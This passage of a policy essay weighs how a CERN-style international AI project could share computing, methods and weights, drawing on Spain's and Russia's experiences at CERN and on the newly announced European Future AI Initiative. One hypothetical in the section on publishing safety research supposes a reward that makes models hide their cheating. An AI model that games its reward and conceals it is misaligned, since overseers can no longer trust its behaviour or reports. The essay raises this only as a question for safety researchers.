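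Spain left CERN at the end of the 1960s, largely because of the cost, and rejoined in 1983. Spanish physicists could read CERN's papers throughout those years, but this was evidently no substitute for taking part in the experiments.

Shared computing could have the same effect in AI. Suppose four members pay equally for a data center and publish all their methods, and one leaves. On the same budget, it can afford only a quarter of the computing. If methods improve sixfold a year, making up the difference would take about nine months. If there were twenty equal members, one that left would fall 20 months behind. At the same rate of improvement, withholding a recipe that cuts the computing needed by a factor of ten delays a departing member by 15 months, so losing the shared computing could deter a small member more than secrecy would. A member that paid half the costs would fall less than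 five months behind, and one that hosted the data center might keep it.

Belfield makes access to advanced chips a key incentive for joining each of the institutions he proposes. Writing in 2024, he thought a training run in 2030 might need tens of millions of chips and 5 gigawatts of power, which would be out of reach for almost any company. He acknowledges that his proposals would be much less compelling if developers found far more efficient algorithms or learned to train models across scattered sites. An open project would face the same risk, and publishing efficient algorithms would make its own data center less necessary.

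The project could also publish with a delay, as the LHC collaborations do with their data. If members got new methods immediately and everyone else got them six months later, a departing state would keep everything it already knew but have to wait six months for each new method.

### What Russia lost at CERN

Russia was never a CERN member state, but its institutes had helped build the LHC's detectors, and its scientists worked there under a cooperation agreement. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, CERN's council suspended Russia's observer status and announced that it intended to end the agreement on its expiry date. The agreement ended on November 30, 2024.

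About 500 scientists affiliated with Russian institutes lost their place in the experiments, along with access to the site and to unreleased data. They could still read CERN's papers and analyze its released data, and they kept the skills they had learned there. Russian physicists employed by institutes in other countries could continue their work. CERN also kept its separate agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research, an international organization based in Dubna, near Moscow.

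CERN gave more than two years' warning, so other institutes could prepare to take over the Russian groups' duties. A project that relied on secrecy could hardly give that much notice, because the departing staff would keep learning more until they left.

Open sharing didn't keep politics out of CERN's work. For almost a year, the LHC collaborations held papers back from journals because they couldn't agree on how to credit Russian institutes, although anyone could read the drafts online.

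The break hurt Russian physicists because no other accelerator can do what the LHC does. A state excluded from an open AI project could start using the published methods the same day if it could afford to rent enough chips elsewhere.

### Why governments might not want an AI CERN

Some European officials already use CERN as a model. In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, announced plans for AI "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips. She described the partnership behind them as "akin to a CERN for AI" (Evertiq, *EU to mobilise €200 billion for AI development*, 2025). She was talking about giving scientists and companies access to large machines, which doesn't settle whether they would have to publish what they made.

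According to *EU supports building large-scale multilingual AI model* (Pala, 2026), the European Commission chose a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn for a project called EUROPA. The consortium is to build a model with more than 400 billion weights that works in all 24 official EU languages. The model is to be openly available. A country that withdrew its support after the release would still have the model, as would countries that never supported it.

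Whether that is a problem depends on the project's purpose. If the members want to spread the benefits of AI, they should be pleased when outsiders use their work. But if they want to catch up with American companies, open sharing would give those companies every improvement they made.

The military uses of AI raise a more serious objection. CERN's founders could promise to stay out of military work because armies had little direct use for measurements of high-energy particles. An AI project couldn't keep that promise just by refusing military contracts, since a model that finds security flaws for a software company can also find them for an attacker. Belfield reports that governments especially worry that future systems could help malicious actors make cyberweapons and even biological weapons. He proposes a partnership, modeled on a fighter aircraft program, that would concentrate frontier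 training at facilities with extensive security controls.

This objection applies most clearly to the weights of a frontier model. If the project published them, anyone could remove the model's safeguards, and nobody could recall the copies. The objection is a weaker reason to withhold methods that rivals already know.

### Publishing some of the work

A project could therefore publish its safety research and older methods while keeping its weights and newest methods secret. Many engineers want to publish, so this would probably help it recruit. It would also let outside researchers check the project's safety claims. But deciding what to publish would be easier in some areas than in others.

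The weights are the easiest case because they are a file the project either releases or doesn't. It could release an old model once somebody else had released one equally capable, including at dangerous tasks. Given the usual lag of open-weight models, the wait might be only four to ten months.

Older methods are also fairly safe to publish. If the project's methods became six times as efficient each year and it published each one after two years, developers who relied only on its publications would always need 36 times as much computation as the project for the same result. With a threefold yearly improvement, they would need 9 times as much. Competitors would have found many of the methods on their own by then, so publishing would reveal even less. But age is only a rough guide to what is safe to publish. Most language models still use the transformer, which dates from 2017, and a two-year-old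 secret could be just as important to the project's current models.

Safety research is the hardest to separate. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an early version of reinforcement learning from human feedback, partly for safety reasons. In 2022 OpenAI used the method to make ChatGPT, and the method became a standard part of building commercial models.

Suppose the project's safety team discovers that a certain reward makes models hide their cheating. Other developers need to know, but a full account would reveal how the project does its reinforcement learning. The team could repeat the experiment on an open-weight model and publish that version, so outsiders could check the result without learning the project's own methods. This wouldn't work if the problem appeared only in the largest models. Publishing the results of tests for dangerous abilities is similarly difficult,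 because details that help developers fix a model can also show an attacker what to ask it.

The members might disagree about these cases. A state with no AI industry would have little to lose by publishing a method that another member's companies hoped to sell. To prevent a single member from delaying publication indefinitely, the project could set a deadline, such as 60 days, after which safety research would become public unless two thirds of the members voted to withhold it.

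If the project shared some of its work openly, the security office would have fewer subjects to protect, but the project would still need compartments for the methods it kept secret.

### The European Future AI Initiative

On December 2, 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland announced the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), a laboratory that will face many of these choices. The founding communiqué, Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), describes it as a way to pool public computing capacity and private investment, together with the European Commission.

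The governments plan to set up a consortium to hold the computing capacity. According to Libnanews, this consortium will be the shareholder of a nonprofit company that runs the laboratory, hires the researchers, chooses the projects and divides the computing time among them. The organizers value the resources for the first phase at more than €1 billion. Private partners have committed €800 million of this over five years in money, computing time and engineering help. These partners include the American chipmaker AMD and Schwarz Digits, the computing division of a German retail group.

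It is unclear whether EFAI will become a joint AI project in the sense used here. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that the lab will work on frontier models to reduce Europe's reliance on American and Chinese providers. Libnanews lists broader research areas, including models of the physical world, new learning methods, simulation and tools for scientific research. The founders have yet to choose the laboratory's managers, who will decide on the first programs.

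The seven governments are considering contributing 100 million GPU-hours a year for five years, equivalent to about 11,400 GPUs running nonstop. A training run of about 10^26 operations, the scale of the largest in 2025, would use about 70% of a year's allowance at the chip speed assumed earlier, provided that the machines were fast enough and the laboratory could connect enough of them.

The founders have not said which sites will provide the hours or how much each state will contribute. If machines in all seven countries provided equal shares, a state that left would keep its own machines but lose access to the other six sevenths of the hours. If methods improved sixfold each year, that loss would set it back by about 13 months. A state with plenty of other computing capacity would lose much less.

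It is also unclear how open EFAI will be. Super Express' *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI. Polska dołącza do technologicznej szarży* treats it as settled that the laboratory will work on open-science principles. Libnanews calls open science an ambition and notes that the communiqué sets no license terms for results, models or weights. The founders also hope some results will lead to new companies, whose investors may want exclusive rights.

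Publishing everything would let each state keep the results if it left, but the American and Chinese providers could use them too. If EFAI shares some results only among its members, as ITER does, its founders will have to decide whether a state that leaves keeps its licenses. The founders expect the laboratory to start operating in the second quarter of 2027, and it would be sensible to decide this before the first researchers arrive.
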